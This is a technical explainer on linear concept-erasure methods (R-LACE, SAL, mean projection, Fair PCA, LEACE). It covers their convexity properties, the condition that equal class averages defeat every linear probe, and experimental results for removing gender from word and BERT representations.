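In this example the result still has two fractional eigenvalues. *Local Linear Convergence of Gradient Methods for Subspace Optimization via Strict Complementarity* (2022) gives a rank condition that explains when that happens. With the eigenvalues in descending order, the step produces a true projection only if the last eigenvalue kept exceeds the next one by at least 1. Here the difference is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If the smallest eigenvalue had been −0.15 instead of 0.20, the difference would have been 1.05, and the shift and clipping would have produced 1, 1, 1 and 0.

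Rounding at the end is safe if the relaxed matrix is close to a true projection, because a bound by Vu and colleagues implies that the rounded subspace is then close to that projection's subspace. Let d be the distance between the two matrices, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. The sines of the angles between the subspaces then have a combined size of at most √2·d. But if the eigenvalues are all near ½, a tiny change in P can alter which eigenvectors rounding keeps.

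### The convexity correction

Ravfogel and colleagues originally described the relaxed game as convex-concave, meaning that the loss is convex in θ for a fixed P and concave in P for a fixed θ. The first claim is true, but the second is false. In the seventh version of the paper, which was corrected to let the eraser move first, they also describe the game as convex-convex and credit David Schneider-Joseph, a co-author of *LEACE*. They concede there that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. The older description of the linear game remains in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022), which extends the game to nonlinear predictors.

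The error is easy to see once θ is fixed, because each weighted sum θᵀPxₙ is then a linear function of P, and a convex loss applied to a linear function is convex. With squared error, for example, (zₙ − θᵀPxₙ)² traces an upward-opening parabola or stays constant as P moves along a straight line. Logistic loss is convex in P for the same reason. Enlarging the set of projections to the Fantope makes that set convex but can't make the loss concave in P.

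This matters because the eraser maximises the loss. Every local maximum of a concave function on a convex set is a global maximum, so a search that keeps climbing can't get stuck at a worse one. A convex function can have several local maxima of different heights at the edge of the set. *Dimensionality Reduction for Binary Data through the Projection of Natural Parameters* uses the Fantope in a variant of principal component analysis for binary data. It chooses the matrix to *minimise* a logistic loss, so convexity in the matrix ensures that any local minimum is a global one. The eraser in R-LACE maximises a similar loss, so convexity doesn't give it the same guarantee.

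A convex-concave game would have offered three advantages, given some conditions such as bounded weights:

- The order of the moves would not affect the value of the game.
- A pair (θ, P) from which neither player gains by deviating, called a saddle point, would exist, and known algorithms would converge to one.
- We could measure how far a candidate pair is from optimal. We would let each player respond as well as possible to the other's move and compare the two resulting losses.

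Even then, the alternating steps of R-LACE could have made the players circle a saddle point without reaching it, as the original paper acknowledged. The paper cited more sophisticated algorithms that avoid this, but they were designed for convex-concave games, so after the correction their guarantees don't apply to R-LACE either.

A saddle point can still exist despite this correction. Suppose some projection P* leaves no linear information about the concept, and let the predictor choose θ = 0. The predictor can't improve against P*, and the eraser can't improve against θ = 0 because every P gives the same loss. The pair (0, P*) is therefore a saddle point, and the two orders of play have the same value. But because the loss is convex in P, a gradient search is no longer guaranteed to find it.

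The two-coordinate example from the previous section shows how the players can keep responding to each other's moves. In that example, X₁ is independent of Z, X₂ = X₁ + Z, and the weights (−1, 1) recover Z exactly. Ignoring the vectors gives an average logistic loss of 0.69. If the probe's weights are fixed at (−1, 1), the eraser can raise the loss above what a constant output would give by choosing a projection for which Pθ is about (−0.5, −0.21). The probe's output then tends to fall when Z rises, and its average loss is 0.86, which is worse than guessing.

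The projected vectors still contain information about Z, even though the projection defeats the current probe. A new probe can bring the loss down to 0.66 by reversing the sign of its weights. The eraser must then respond to different weights, and the cycle can continue. Deleting (0, 1) instead would end the cycle, because no probe could then get a loss below 0.69. Against the original probe, however, that projection leaves weights of (−1, 0) and a lower average loss, 0.81, so an eraser that responds only to the current probe chooses the worse projection.

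### What the relaxation buys

Relaxing a problem can change its answer, because the best matrix in the larger set might not be a projection. For this game, the definitions imply that the relaxation is exact if the predictor's weights can be any size.

The predictor's output for an input x is θᵀPx, which equals (Pθ)ᵀx. As θ runs through all possible weight vectors, Pθ runs through the *range* of P, the subspace of vectors that P can produce. The predictor's smallest loss therefore depends only on that range. This loss is the same whether P shrinks a surviving direction by 1% or by 99%, since the predictor can compensate with larger weights.

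Every matrix in the Fantope has rank at least D − K, because its eigenvalues add up to D − K and none exceeds 1. Its range therefore contains a subspace of that dimension. Replacing the matrix with the true projection onto that subspace gives the predictor fewer effective weight vectors to choose from, so its smallest loss stays the same or rises. No fractional matrix can beat every true projection, so the best value in the Fantope equals the best value in the original game.

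The same argument shows that rounding can't help a predictor with unlimited weights. If P has rank above D − K, rounding deletes some directions that P had only shrunk, so the new range is part of the old one. But if rounding deletes the wrong directions, the concept remains readable.

The drawback is that a fractional matrix removes no information if all its eigenvalues are positive. In the two-coordinate example, suppose P = diag(0.999, 0.001), which almost deletes the second coordinate. A probe with weights of about (−1.001, 1000) still outputs X₂ − X₁ = Z, as a probe on the unedited vectors could. Scaling these weights up further brings the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero. The eraser's objective therefore stays at 0 while the small eigenvalue is positive and jumps to 0.69 when it is exactly zero, so the objective doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to the answer.

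The exact objective is constant in the interior of the Fantope. Any P with only positive eigenvalues has the whole space as its range, so the predictor's smallest loss is the same for all such matrices. If a best θ exists, it satisfies Pg = 0, and g must be zero because P is invertible. The eraser's gradient θgᵀ is then also zero, so an algorithm that fully trained the predictor before every step on P would have no gradient to follow.

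R-LACE avoids this because the probe in its training loop is imperfect. One gradient step on θ changes the effective weights Pθ by −α·P²g, so along a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 the probe learns 100 times more slowly than along an unshrunk one. After a limited number of steps, shrinking a direction has much the same effect as deleting it. Weight decay on the probe strengthens this effect. If the penalty is half of 0.0001 times the squared length of the weights, the weights (−1.001, 1000) would add about 50 to the average loss, while recovering Z could reduce it by at most 0.69. The game played in training is therefore smoother than the one in the definition, and its gradients can guide P towards useful directions.

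That smoothness disappears once someone releases the vectors, because a later probe can have weights of any size. The user of R-LACE has to apply the rounded projection, not the relaxed matrix, and should run the check with a new probe on the rounded version. A probe trained briefly on vectors transformed by the relaxed matrix could fail to detect gender that a larger weight would recover.

To measure how close the relaxed matrix comes to a true projection, Ravfogel and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues after optimisation on GloVe vectors. Their text gives K = 6 for this plot, but the caption gives K = 7. The six largest eigenvalues were close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so the plot must describe the removed directions, or I − P in the notation used here. The matrix applied to the 300-dimensional vectors, P, would then have 294 eigenvalues near 1 and six near 0.

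The convexity that invalidates the guarantee may help explain this result. For a fixed θ, the loss is convex in P, and a convex function on the Fantope reaches its maximum at an extreme point, which is a true projection. The eraser's steps therefore tend to push P away from fractional eigenvalues. When every eigenvalue is close to zero or one, rounding changes the matrix little. However, a projection onto the wrong subspace would have the same eigenvalues, so the newly trained probe is needed to check whether R-LACE has found the right one.

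## How do spectral methods choose the directions to remove?

Spectral methods use only the covariance between the representation and the concept, which a standard matrix decomposition turns into a list of directions. They therefore need no search, whereas R-LACE has to search for its projection and is not guaranteed to find the best one. The main spectral method is SAL, by Shao and colleagues. It keeps the directions that most users of the decomposition discard, which are the "gold" in the paper's title.

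### The SAL algorithm

Write each label as a *one-hot* vector, which has one entry per class, with a 1 for the example's own class and 0 elsewhere. With C classes, SAL runs as follows:

1. Subtract the averages from the representations and the labels.
2. Estimate the D × C matrix Σ_XZ by averaging xₙzₙᵀ over the N examples.
3. Compute its singular value decomposition, Σ_XZ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with D entries, and the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with C entries.
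4. Choose K and set P = I − u₁u₁ᵀ − … − u_Ku_Kᵀ.

Each uᵢ is a direction in the representation, and each vᵢ is a weighting of the classes, such as "nouns minus verbs". For any unit vectors u and v, the covariance between u·X and v·Z is uᵀΣ_XZ v. The first pair (u₁, v₁) maximizes this covariance, and the maximum is σ₁. Each later pair maximizes it among vectors perpendicular to the earlier ones. SAL deletes the top uᵢ, whereas people normally keep the top pairs to summarize how two sets of variables are related. The University of Edinburgh's *Erasure of Information from Neural Representations* describes this as "flipping singular value decomposition on its head".

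### An example with three classes

Suppose the concept is part of speech, and a third of the words are nouns, a third verbs and a third adjectives. The representation has three coordinates, with these averages:

- nouns: (3, 1, 6)
- verbs: (−3, 1, 6)
- adjectives: (0, −2, 6)

The overall average is (0, 0, 6). *LEACE* proves that each column of Σ_XZ is the probability of a class times the difference between that class's average and the overall average. Here that gives

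Σ_XZ = [ 1, −1, 0 ; ⅓, ⅓, −⅔ ; 0, 0, 0 ]

with semicolons between the rows. The three columns add up to zero, because deviations from an overall average always cancel when weighted by class size. At most two of them are therefore independent, and the matrix has rank two. In general, C classes give a rank of at most C − 1.

| Pair | Direction in X | Weights on nouns, verbs, adjectives | Singular value |
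| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.41, 0.41, −0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0 |

The first pair contrasts nouns with verbs, and the second contrasts both with adjectives. With K = 1, nouns and verbs have the same average, (0, 1, 6), but the average for adjectives is still different, at (0, −2, 6). With K = 2, all three averages become (0, 0, 6). Deleting the third direction as well would remove information without further reducing the covariance.

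Shao and colleagues set a threshold α ≥ 1 and choose the smallest K for which σ₁/σ_{K+1} exceeds α. They see no reason to go beyond the rank of the matrix. In the example, σ₁/σ₂ is 1.73, so a threshold of 1.5 gives K = 1 and leaves adjectives detectable, while a threshold of 2 gives K = 2. Choosing α therefore means judging which covariances are small enough to ignore. The rule can also overlook a rare class, because each column is multiplied by its class probability. A class containing 1% of the examples may lie far from the others and still have a small singular value. Setting K to the full rank avoids this problem and is certain to defeat linear probes, as the next section explains.

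### What the related methods maximise

SAL has three close relatives in classical statistics, each of which looks for directions that maximise some quantity:

- *Principal component analysis* (PCA) maximises uᵀΣ_XX u, the variance of X along the unit vector u. Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of X with itself, so the concept plays no part.
- *Partial least squares* maximises the covariance uᵀΣ_XZ v over unit vectors u and v.
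- *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) maximises the correlation, uᵀΣ_XZ v / √(uᵀΣ_XX u · vᵀΣ_ZZ v). Dividing by the spread of X means that a direction can score highly even if the data hardly vary along it.

Partial least squares and SAL find the same first pair of directions. In the partial least squares game, the eraser's best move is to delete the top eigenvectors of a matrix proportional to Σ_XZ Σ_XZᵀ. These are the top left singular vectors u₁, u₂, … of Σ_XZ, which SAL also removes.

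The two-coordinate example used earlier, with X₂ = X₁ + Z, shows how far the three criteria can diverge:

| Method and its first direction | Variance of X | Covariance with Z | Correlation with Z | Covariance left after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA: (0.53, 0.85) | 2.62 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Partial least squares and SAL: (0, 1) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 |
| CCA: (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

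CCA finds the direction that predicts Z perfectly, but deleting that direction leaves the most covariance behind. When the concept is coded in one column, the CCA direction is Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XZ, the weight vector of a linear regression. Deleting it is therefore the same as one round of INLP with a regression probe, and it fails for the same reason.

### Mean projection

For a two-valued concept there is an even simpler route to SAL's direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proposes *mean projection*, which deletes the line joining the two class averages:

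P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), with w = μ₁ − μ₀

When the labels are 0 and 1, Σ_XZ has a single column, which is parallel to w, so mean projection and SAL with K = 1 are the same eraser, as *LEACE* also notes.

With C classes, mean projection needs to remove C − 1 directions. The paper's experiment on female-biased, male-biased and neutral words in GloVe removed the differences between the neutral average and each of the other two averages. A linear probe's accuracy then fell to about 34%, close to the one-third expected from guessing. Any C − 1 linearly independent differences between class averages span the same subspace as the columns of the centred Σ_XZ, so SAL removes the same subspace at full rank. Unlike mean projection, SAL also ranks the directions, which helps anyone who wants to remove fewer of them.

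Averages are sensitive to outliers. Suppose that after the projection, nine in ten words of one class lie at +1 on some line and the tenth lies at −9, while the other class is the mirror image. Both averages are 0, but a probe that splits the line at 0 is right 90% of the time. The paper therefore offers a second method, which removes the direction joining the classes' *Tukey medians* instead of their averages. A class's Tukey median is a point that maximizes the smallest number of the class's points on either side of any flat boundary through it.

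This choice guarantees that any linear probe misclassifies at least n/(D + 1) points when each class has n points in D dimensions. For 7,500 words per class in 300 dimensions, that is only 25 mistakes, and computing Tukey medians in so many dimensions is very slow, so the paper recommends mean projection in practice.

### Fair PCA

PCA and erasure can also be combined in one problem. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, wanted a small number of coordinates that preserve as much variance as possible and reveal nothing about a person's demographic group. Ideally no function of the new coordinates would carry any information about the group, but a linear projection can't always achieve that. They settled for coordinates whose linear combinations are all uncorrelated with the group:

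maximise trace(UᵀΣ_XX U), subject to UᵀU = I and UᵀΣ_XZ = 0

The columns of U are the D − K directions to keep. The trace is the variance along them, and the second constraint forbids any covariance with the concept. The solution takes three steps:

1. Find a matrix R whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning everything perpendicular to the columns of Σ_XZ.
2. Run ordinary PCA inside that subspace, by taking the D − K eigenvectors of RᵀΣ_XX R with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix Λ.
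3. Set U = RΛ.

For two groups and K = 1, the PCA step removes no further directions, so Fair PCA keeps the same subspace as mean projection. For larger K, Fair PCA also removes the remaining directions with the least variance, which compresses the data but gives no further protection against a linear probe.

Kleindessner and colleagues showed that making the group averages equal sometimes achieves the original, stronger goal that no classifier can tell the groups apart. It does so when both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, because then only their averages differ, but real groups usually differ in other ways too.

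The method can also hide gender and race together if their label columns are placed side by side in Z. To equalise true positive rates for a particular task, Kleindessner and colleagues fit the projection only on examples with a positive task label. To trade fairness for accuracy, they append the ordinary PCA coordinates multiplied by a small number λ. A classifier with a penalty on large weights can hardly use these coordinates, but an unpenalised one can scale them back up, just as it can undo the fractional matrices of R-LACE.

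### Why did SAL need two directions on GloVe?

When Shao and colleagues deleted SAL's first direction from the GloVe data, a linear probe still predicted gender perfectly. Deleting the second direction as well reduced the probe's accuracy to 50.2%. Gender has two classes in this data, so deleting one direction should have been enough. On almost the same data, a single mean projection reduced accuracy to 50.6%, although the two methods should be identical.

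The likely cause is step 1 of the algorithm. Shao and colleagues assume that X and Z have mean zero, but their formula for estimating the matrix doesn't subtract any averages. Whether this matters depends on how they coded the labels. Their description of the GloVe experiment gives the labels as +1 and −1, whereas *LEACE* describes the labels in all their experiments as one-hot. With two equally large classes whose averages are μ₊ and μ₋, the possibilities are:

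| Labels | Averages subtracted? | Columns of the matrix | Rank | Directions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One column of +1 and −1 | No | ½(μ₊ − μ₋) | 1 | 1 |
| One-hot | Yes | ¼(μ₊ − μ₋) and its negative | 1 | 1 |
| One-hot | No | ½μ₊ and ½μ₋ | 2 | Usually 2 |

Only the last row fits the GloVe result. For that case, let m = ½(μ₊ + μ₋) be the common mean and δ = ½(μ₊ − μ₋) half the difference. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives ½(mmᵀ + δδᵀ). If μ₊ and μ₋ have the same length, m and δ are perpendicular, and the first singular vector points along whichever is longer. When the two classes share a large common component, m is longer. Deleting m shifts both classes equally and leaves the difference between them intact, so the probe's accuracy stays at 100%. Deleting the second direction, δ, erases gender.

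*Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) also used SAL and set K to the rank of the matrix, which ranged from 2 to 6. This suggests that the matrix was not centred, because some of the experiments concerned only binary gender, for which a centred matrix would have rank 1. The results for tweets in the original SAL paper are consistent with this. When 70% of positive tweets were in African American English, deleting one direction left the TPR gap at 0.31, and deleting two reduced it to 0.11. This evidence is indirect, and only the code that produced the results could settle whether it subtracted the averages.

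Omitting the centring could do more harm than wasting a dimension, as the three-class example shows. Without centring, its singular values are 3.46, 1.41 and 0.82, and the largest belongs to the third coordinate, which averages 6 in every class. The threshold α = 2, which correctly gave K = 2 before, now gives K = 1 because 3.46/1.41 = 2.45 exceeds 2. SAL would then delete only the third coordinate and leave the class averages as far apart as before. Subtracting the average from either X or Z prevents this, and Fair PCA subtracts it from the labels.

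Removing the extra directions seems to have done little damage to the GloVe embeddings. The SimLex-999 correlation rose from 0.371 to 0.391, and the nearest neighbours of ten randomly chosen words hardly changed. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after SAL had removed 30 directions, so Shao and colleagues developed a kernel version.

### Computing cost

Estimating Σ_XZ takes about N·D·C multiplications, and decomposing it takes on the order of D·C² more. For the 7,350 GloVe training words, with 300 coordinates and two label columns, the first step takes about 4.4 million multiplications, which is trivial for a modern processor. Fair PCA needs more computation, on the order of ND² + D³, because it also uses the full covariance matrix of X and its eigenvectors. INLP is slower still because it trains its probes one after another.

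Shao and colleagues timed how long SAL and INLP each took to find a projection on the same 2.2 GHz processor. They did not time the step of applying the projection, which is a matrix multiplication in both methods.

| Data | SAL | INLP | INLP time ÷ SAL time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.03 seconds | 50 seconds | about 1,700 |
| Tweets | 0.37 seconds | 100 minutes | about 16,000 |
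| Biographies, FastText vectors | 0.16 seconds | 7 minutes | about 2,600 |
| Biographies, BERT vectors | 0.35 seconds | 35 minutes | 6,000 |

The exact ratios depend on how many rounds INLP runs and how it trains its probes, but no reasonable setting would close gaps this large. Mean projection should be about as fast as SAL, since it needs only the class averages. A wait of 100 minutes may be acceptable for a single dataset, but it becomes a serious obstacle when someone wants to erase a concept at every layer of a large network.

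## When is it certain that no linear classifier can recover the concept?

Mean projection, Fair PCA and full-rank SAL all give every class the same average vector. R-LACE searches for a projection after which even the best linear probe does no better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that these two goals are equivalent for convex losses, so comparing the class averages is enough to tell whether a linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

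### What linear guardedness means

Suppose the concept has C classes. A linear predictor gives each class a score,

η(x) = b + Θx

where b holds one intercept per class and Θ has one row of weights per class. A loss L(η(x), z) measures how badly the scores fit the true class z. It has to be convex in the scores, as squared error, logistic loss and the hinge loss of a support vector machine all are. A predictor that ignores the representation has Θ = 0, and the lowest expected loss it can reach is

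L₀ = inf over b of E[L(b, Z)]

For two equally common classes and logistic loss, L₀ is ln 2, or about 0.69. X *linearly guards* Z if, for every convex loss, no choice of b and Θ brings the expected loss below L₀.

The formal definition in *LEACE* instead requires that no other random vector would make Z harder to predict. The two definitions are equivalent because a vector that always equals zero limits the predictor to constants, and no representation can make Z harder to predict than that.

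### Equal averages are the exact condition

Write π_j for the probability of class j, μ_j for the average of X within that class, and μ for the overall average. If every class has a nonzero probability, the following are equivalent:

- X linearly guards Z.
- Every class has the same average, so μ_j = μ for all j.
- The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ is zero.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class.

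It is easy to show that the last three are equivalent. Column j of Σ_XZ is π_j(μ_j − μ), which is zero exactly when μ_j = μ. The average score in class j is b + Θμ_j, which is the same in every class for every Θ only if the μ_j are equal.

The proof that equal averages guard the concept uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within class j the label is fixed, so the loss is a convex function of the scores, and

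E[L(b + ΘX, j) | Z = j] ≥ L(b + Θμ_j, j) = L(b + Θμ, j)

The equality holds because μ_j = μ. Averaging over the classes shows that the predictor's expected loss is at least E[L(c, Z)], where c = b + Θμ. Since c is the same for every example, E[L(c, Z)] is the loss of a constant predictor and can't be below L₀.

For the converse, logistic loss (in its softmax form for several classes) is enough. The best constant predictor gives class i the probability π_i. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class i is the predicted probability of that class minus Z_i, which is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everyone else. At Θ = 0, the gradient with respect to the weights for class i is therefore

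E[(π_i − Z_i)X] = π_iμ − π_iμ_i = −π_i(μ_i − μ)

This gradient is minus column i of Σ_XZ. If X guards Z, then Θ = 0 minimises the loss, so the gradient is zero and μ_i = μ. If some class average differs from μ, a small step against the gradient brings the loss below L₀.

The converse requires only one loss, so a representation that makes logistic regression useless also makes every linear predictor with a convex loss useless. Squared error works as a test in the same way, which is why the exact solution of the regression game also solves the logistic game. *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models, relies on the squared-error version to recast erasure as controlling covariance. For a continuous concept such as age, *LEACE* extends its result only to squared error.

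### How many dimensions must go?

A linear eraser, with or without an added constant, has the form r(x) = Px + c. The constant doesn't affect covariances, so

Cov(r(X), Z) = PΣ_XZ

The eraser guards the concept exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. The smallest sufficient K is therefore the rank of Σ_XZ, which is at most C − 1. The rank is lower if the class averages lie in a space of fewer than C − 1 dimensions. For example, three classes whose averages lie on one line need only one deletion.

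Removing one dimension is always enough to prevent linear classifiers from recovering a two-valued concept. Ravfogel and colleagues had found this experimentally for gender and called it surprising. In the corrected version of their paper, they credit *LEACE* with the proof.

The condition restricts which subspace P deletes but not which subspace it projects onto. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections delete the same subspace, linear classifiers retrained on the two sets of edited vectors make the same predictions, provided the loss is strictly convex and there is no penalty on the weights. This is because an invertible linear map turns one set of vectors into the other. The subspace P projects onto does matter if the classifier has a weight penalty or isn't retrained.

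### Which methods meet the condition?

SAL guards the concept if K equals the rank of Σ_XZ, because the K singular vectors it removes then span all the columns. With a smaller K, some covariance remains. When K equals the rank, the guarantee holds even without subtracting the averages, a step Shao and colleagues may have skipped. The columns are then π_jμ_j, and removing their span sends every class average to zero.

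Mean projection guards the concept by construction, with an exact guarantee for convex losses. For the Tukey-median version, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* gives a guarantee on the number of misclassified points. This version has an exact guarantee for convex losses only if its direction happens to match the difference in means.

Fair PCA imposes zero covariance as a constraint, so it guards whenever the target dimension is low enough to satisfy that constraint. For C groups, Kleindessner and colleagues require a target dimension of at most D − C + 1. To hide two genders and five racial groups together, the method must remove (2 − 1) + (5 − 1) = 5 dimensions. This guards each attribute but not their combinations. Suppose four groups are equally large, and on some line black women and white men average +1 while black men and white women average −1. Women and men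 then both average 0, as do black and white people, yet a linear probe can still learn something about which of the four groups a person belongs to. Guarding the combinations requires coding each one as a separate class.

A fixed number of INLP rounds does not guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the concept. In an experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, *LEACE* needed to delete only 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* gives a geometric explanation for the case where the probe is a support vector machine and the classes are perfectly separable. The probe's weight vector then depends only on the points at the outer edge of each class, so moving the interior points changes the class averages without changing the direction that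 INLP deletes.

R-LACE guards the concept only if its search finds a projection that meets the condition, and it has no guarantee of convergence.

### The one-dimensional game has a known answer

For a two-valued concept and K = 1, the theorem identifies the projection that R-LACE searches for. The papers leave this link implicit, so the following derives it from their results.

Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the two class averages, assume it isn't zero, and give the probe an intercept. An orthogonal projection that removes one dimension has the form P = I − wwᵀ for a unit vector w. After the projection, the averages differ by

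Pδ = δ − (w·δ)w

This is zero only if δ is a multiple of w. The only guarding projection is therefore

P* = I − δδᵀ/(δᵀδ)

The predictor can't get its loss below L₀ against P*, and L₀ is the highest loss the eraser can force. Any other projection leaves the averages different, so the gradient step from the proof takes the logistic loss below L₀. P* is therefore the unique solution of the game. Mean projection and SAL with K = 1 both give this same projection, so R-LACE uses gradients to search for a direction that SAL computes from two averages.

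If K is larger than 1, the eraser wins by removing any K-dimensional subspace that contains δ, as in the regression game. The optimal loss is the same whichever K − 1 unneeded directions are removed along with δ, so two runs of R-LACE from different starting points could delete different information and both be optimal.

The intercept matters because Ravfogel and colleagues wrote their game without one. The same gradient argument then shows that the eraser should delete π₁μ₁ − π₀μ₀. This vector is parallel to δ if the classes are equally large or the data have been centred. Otherwise the two directions can differ, and a later probe with an intercept could use the difference.

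The result also gives an easy way to check R-LACE, by computing the cosine between the direction it removed and the mean difference δ. At a cosine of 0.98, about 20% of the length of δ remains.

### A convex loss is not the same as accuracy

Accuracy counts mistakes, and that count isn't a convex function of the scores. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it, which is why outliers could leave a probe 90% accurate in the earlier example of mean projection. A smaller example shows how logistic regression misses such a rule. Take a single coordinate and two equally common classes:

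| Class | Probability 2/3 | Probability 1/3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| B | +1 | −2 | 0 |

Classes A and B have the same average, so the coordinate linearly guards the class. But predicting B for positive values and A for negative ones is right two times in three. Logistic regression won't find this rule, because its loss is lowest when the weight is zero. A weight of 1 raises the average loss from 0.69 to 0.92, since the misclassified points lie twice as far from the threshold as the others and the loss penalises them heavily.

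More extreme outliers can push the accuracy as close to 100% as we like, but never all the way, because a flat boundary that separated the classes perfectly would put their averages on different sides.

A linear score can also reveal the concept through how it ranks members of the two groups. In the example, a member of B has a higher value than a member of A in 4/9 of pairs, whereas an uninformative score would give one half. This measure is called AUROC, and He and colleagues note that equal averages don't make it one half for every linear score. A logistic probe fitted to optimality would still have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, because its output is constant. The usual probe can therefore miss information that a different linear rule would recover.

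Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, illustrate the gap between loss and accuracy with a probe that gives the correct class a probability only slightly above one half. If that probability is always 51%, every answer is right, but the loss is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 from giving each class one half. A probe with unlimited weights could scale them up and bring this loss toward zero, so the example applies mainly to probes with a weight penalty or too little training.

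They therefore also define guardedness by accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier beat the majority rate by more than ε. For two equally large groups, this limits how much a two-way linear classifier's selection rates can differ between them. Suppose a classifier selects nurses, and its selection rates for women and men differ by g. Guessing gender from its answer would be right with probability ½ + g/2, so g is at most 2ε. If no linear classifier can identify gender with more than 51% accuracy, the selection rates differ by at most two percentage points. Equal averages alone don't give this bound, since in the table the rule "positive" selects one third of class A and two thirds of class B.

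### Averages from a sample

The theorem concerns the true averages, but an eraser uses averages estimated from the training data. Averages that agree on the training data will usually differ slightly from each other on new data.

A simplified calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose the coordinates are independent within each class and have variance 1, and that n examples include a share p from one class. In each direction, the estimated mean difference then has an error variance of 1/(np(1 − p)). Mean projection deletes the estimated difference, so what remains of the true difference comes from the errors in the other D − 1 directions. Its expected squared length is about

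(D − 1)/(np(1 − p))

For 7,350 words, 300 coordinates and equal classes, this is 0.16, so the averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the classes were normally distributed, a probe along the remaining direction could reach 58% accuracy. With the 255,710 training biographies, also reduced to 300 coordinates, the distance falls to about 0.07 standard deviations. These figures are rough because real coordinates are correlated.

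The theorem guarantees that an unpenalised logistic probe will learn nothing from the examples used to compute the averages, so a score near the majority rate after training on them is no evidence about new data. A stricter test of the eraser is to train the probe on labelled examples that the eraser never used.

### Nonlinear and stacked classifiers

*Representation Surgery* (2024) points out that matching the classes' averages doesn't change their covariances, so nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept. For example, if both classes average 0 but one is more spread out, a point's distance from 0 helps predict its class. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore supplements the linear test with a nonlinear probe and with separate linear probes inside each task class.

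A less obvious leak arises when a linear classifier for some task makes predictions from the erased vectors and a second classifier receives only those predictions. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell asked whether the predictions could reveal the concept. Earlier work, including the paper that introduced INLP, had implied that they couldn't, because both classifiers are linear.

When the task and the concept each have two values, the answers are provably safe if the probes that define guardedness also round their probabilities to one of two fixed values, depending on whether they are above or below one half. A rounded linear probe applied to a yes-or-no answer is equivalent to a single rounded linear probe on the vectors, so it can't extract more than such a probe on the vectors could. Without the rounding, equal averages don't guarantee that the answers are safe, as the example with classes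 A and B shows.

The protection can fail completely when a classifier has more than two labels. For example, if women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), all equally common, both groups average (0, 0). A classifier with four labels can identify each point's quadrant using the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), multiplied by a large number. A second classifier can then recover gender by learning which two quadrants contain women. Although each of the four scores is linear, picking the largest is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved that the same construction works whenever flat boundaries through the origin cut the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept.

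They tested both cases on BERT vectors of the biographies after R-LACE had removed gender. For 15 random pairs of occupations, ordinary two-way occupation classifiers revealed far less about gender than the original vectors. Two-way classifiers trained to reveal gender leaked more, but still less than the original vectors. With four to eight labels, classifiers trained to reveal gender recovered almost all the information about it.

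However, those labels were learned in training to expose gender and were not occupations, so the pair of classifiers is a small neural network with four to eight hidden units. The experiment shows that a multiclass linear classifier can leak an erased concept, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier for all 28 occupations would leak.

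## Do the game and spectral methods beat iterative projection in experiments?

In the first experiments, published in 2022, R-LACE and SAL stopped linear probes from recovering the concept after removing one or two dimensions, whereas INLP had to remove a dozen or more. They also usually preserved more accuracy on the main task. Their advantage on fairness is much less clear. INLP often left a smaller TPR gap on the biographies, and SAL did less well in later tests on larger language models.

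### Word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE and INLP to the two GloVe classes, removing between 1 and 20 dimensions, and trained a new linear probe after each projection. R-LACE reduced the probe's accuracy from 100% to about 50% no matter how many dimensions it removed, even just one, while INLP had not reached that level after removing 20.

This result contradicted the earlier hypothesis of Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) that several directions carry a concept, which they inferred because new classifiers could often recover the concept after one deletion. Many weight vectors do predict gender on GloVe, including perpendicular ones, but deleting the single direction between the class averages disables all of them.

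The number of rounds INLP needs depends on the setup. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports an accuracy of 50.5% after 14 rounds in an independent reproduction that used support vector machines as probes. A single mean projection, which is the exact solution of the one-dimensional game, did about as well.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether mathematics words lie closer to male names than art words do. Its score d is 0 if there is no such association, and a small p-value means that chance is unlikely to explain the score. Each method removed one dimension:

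| Word groups | d before | d after INLP | d after R-LACE | p after INLP | p after R-LACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and art | 1.57 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.062 |
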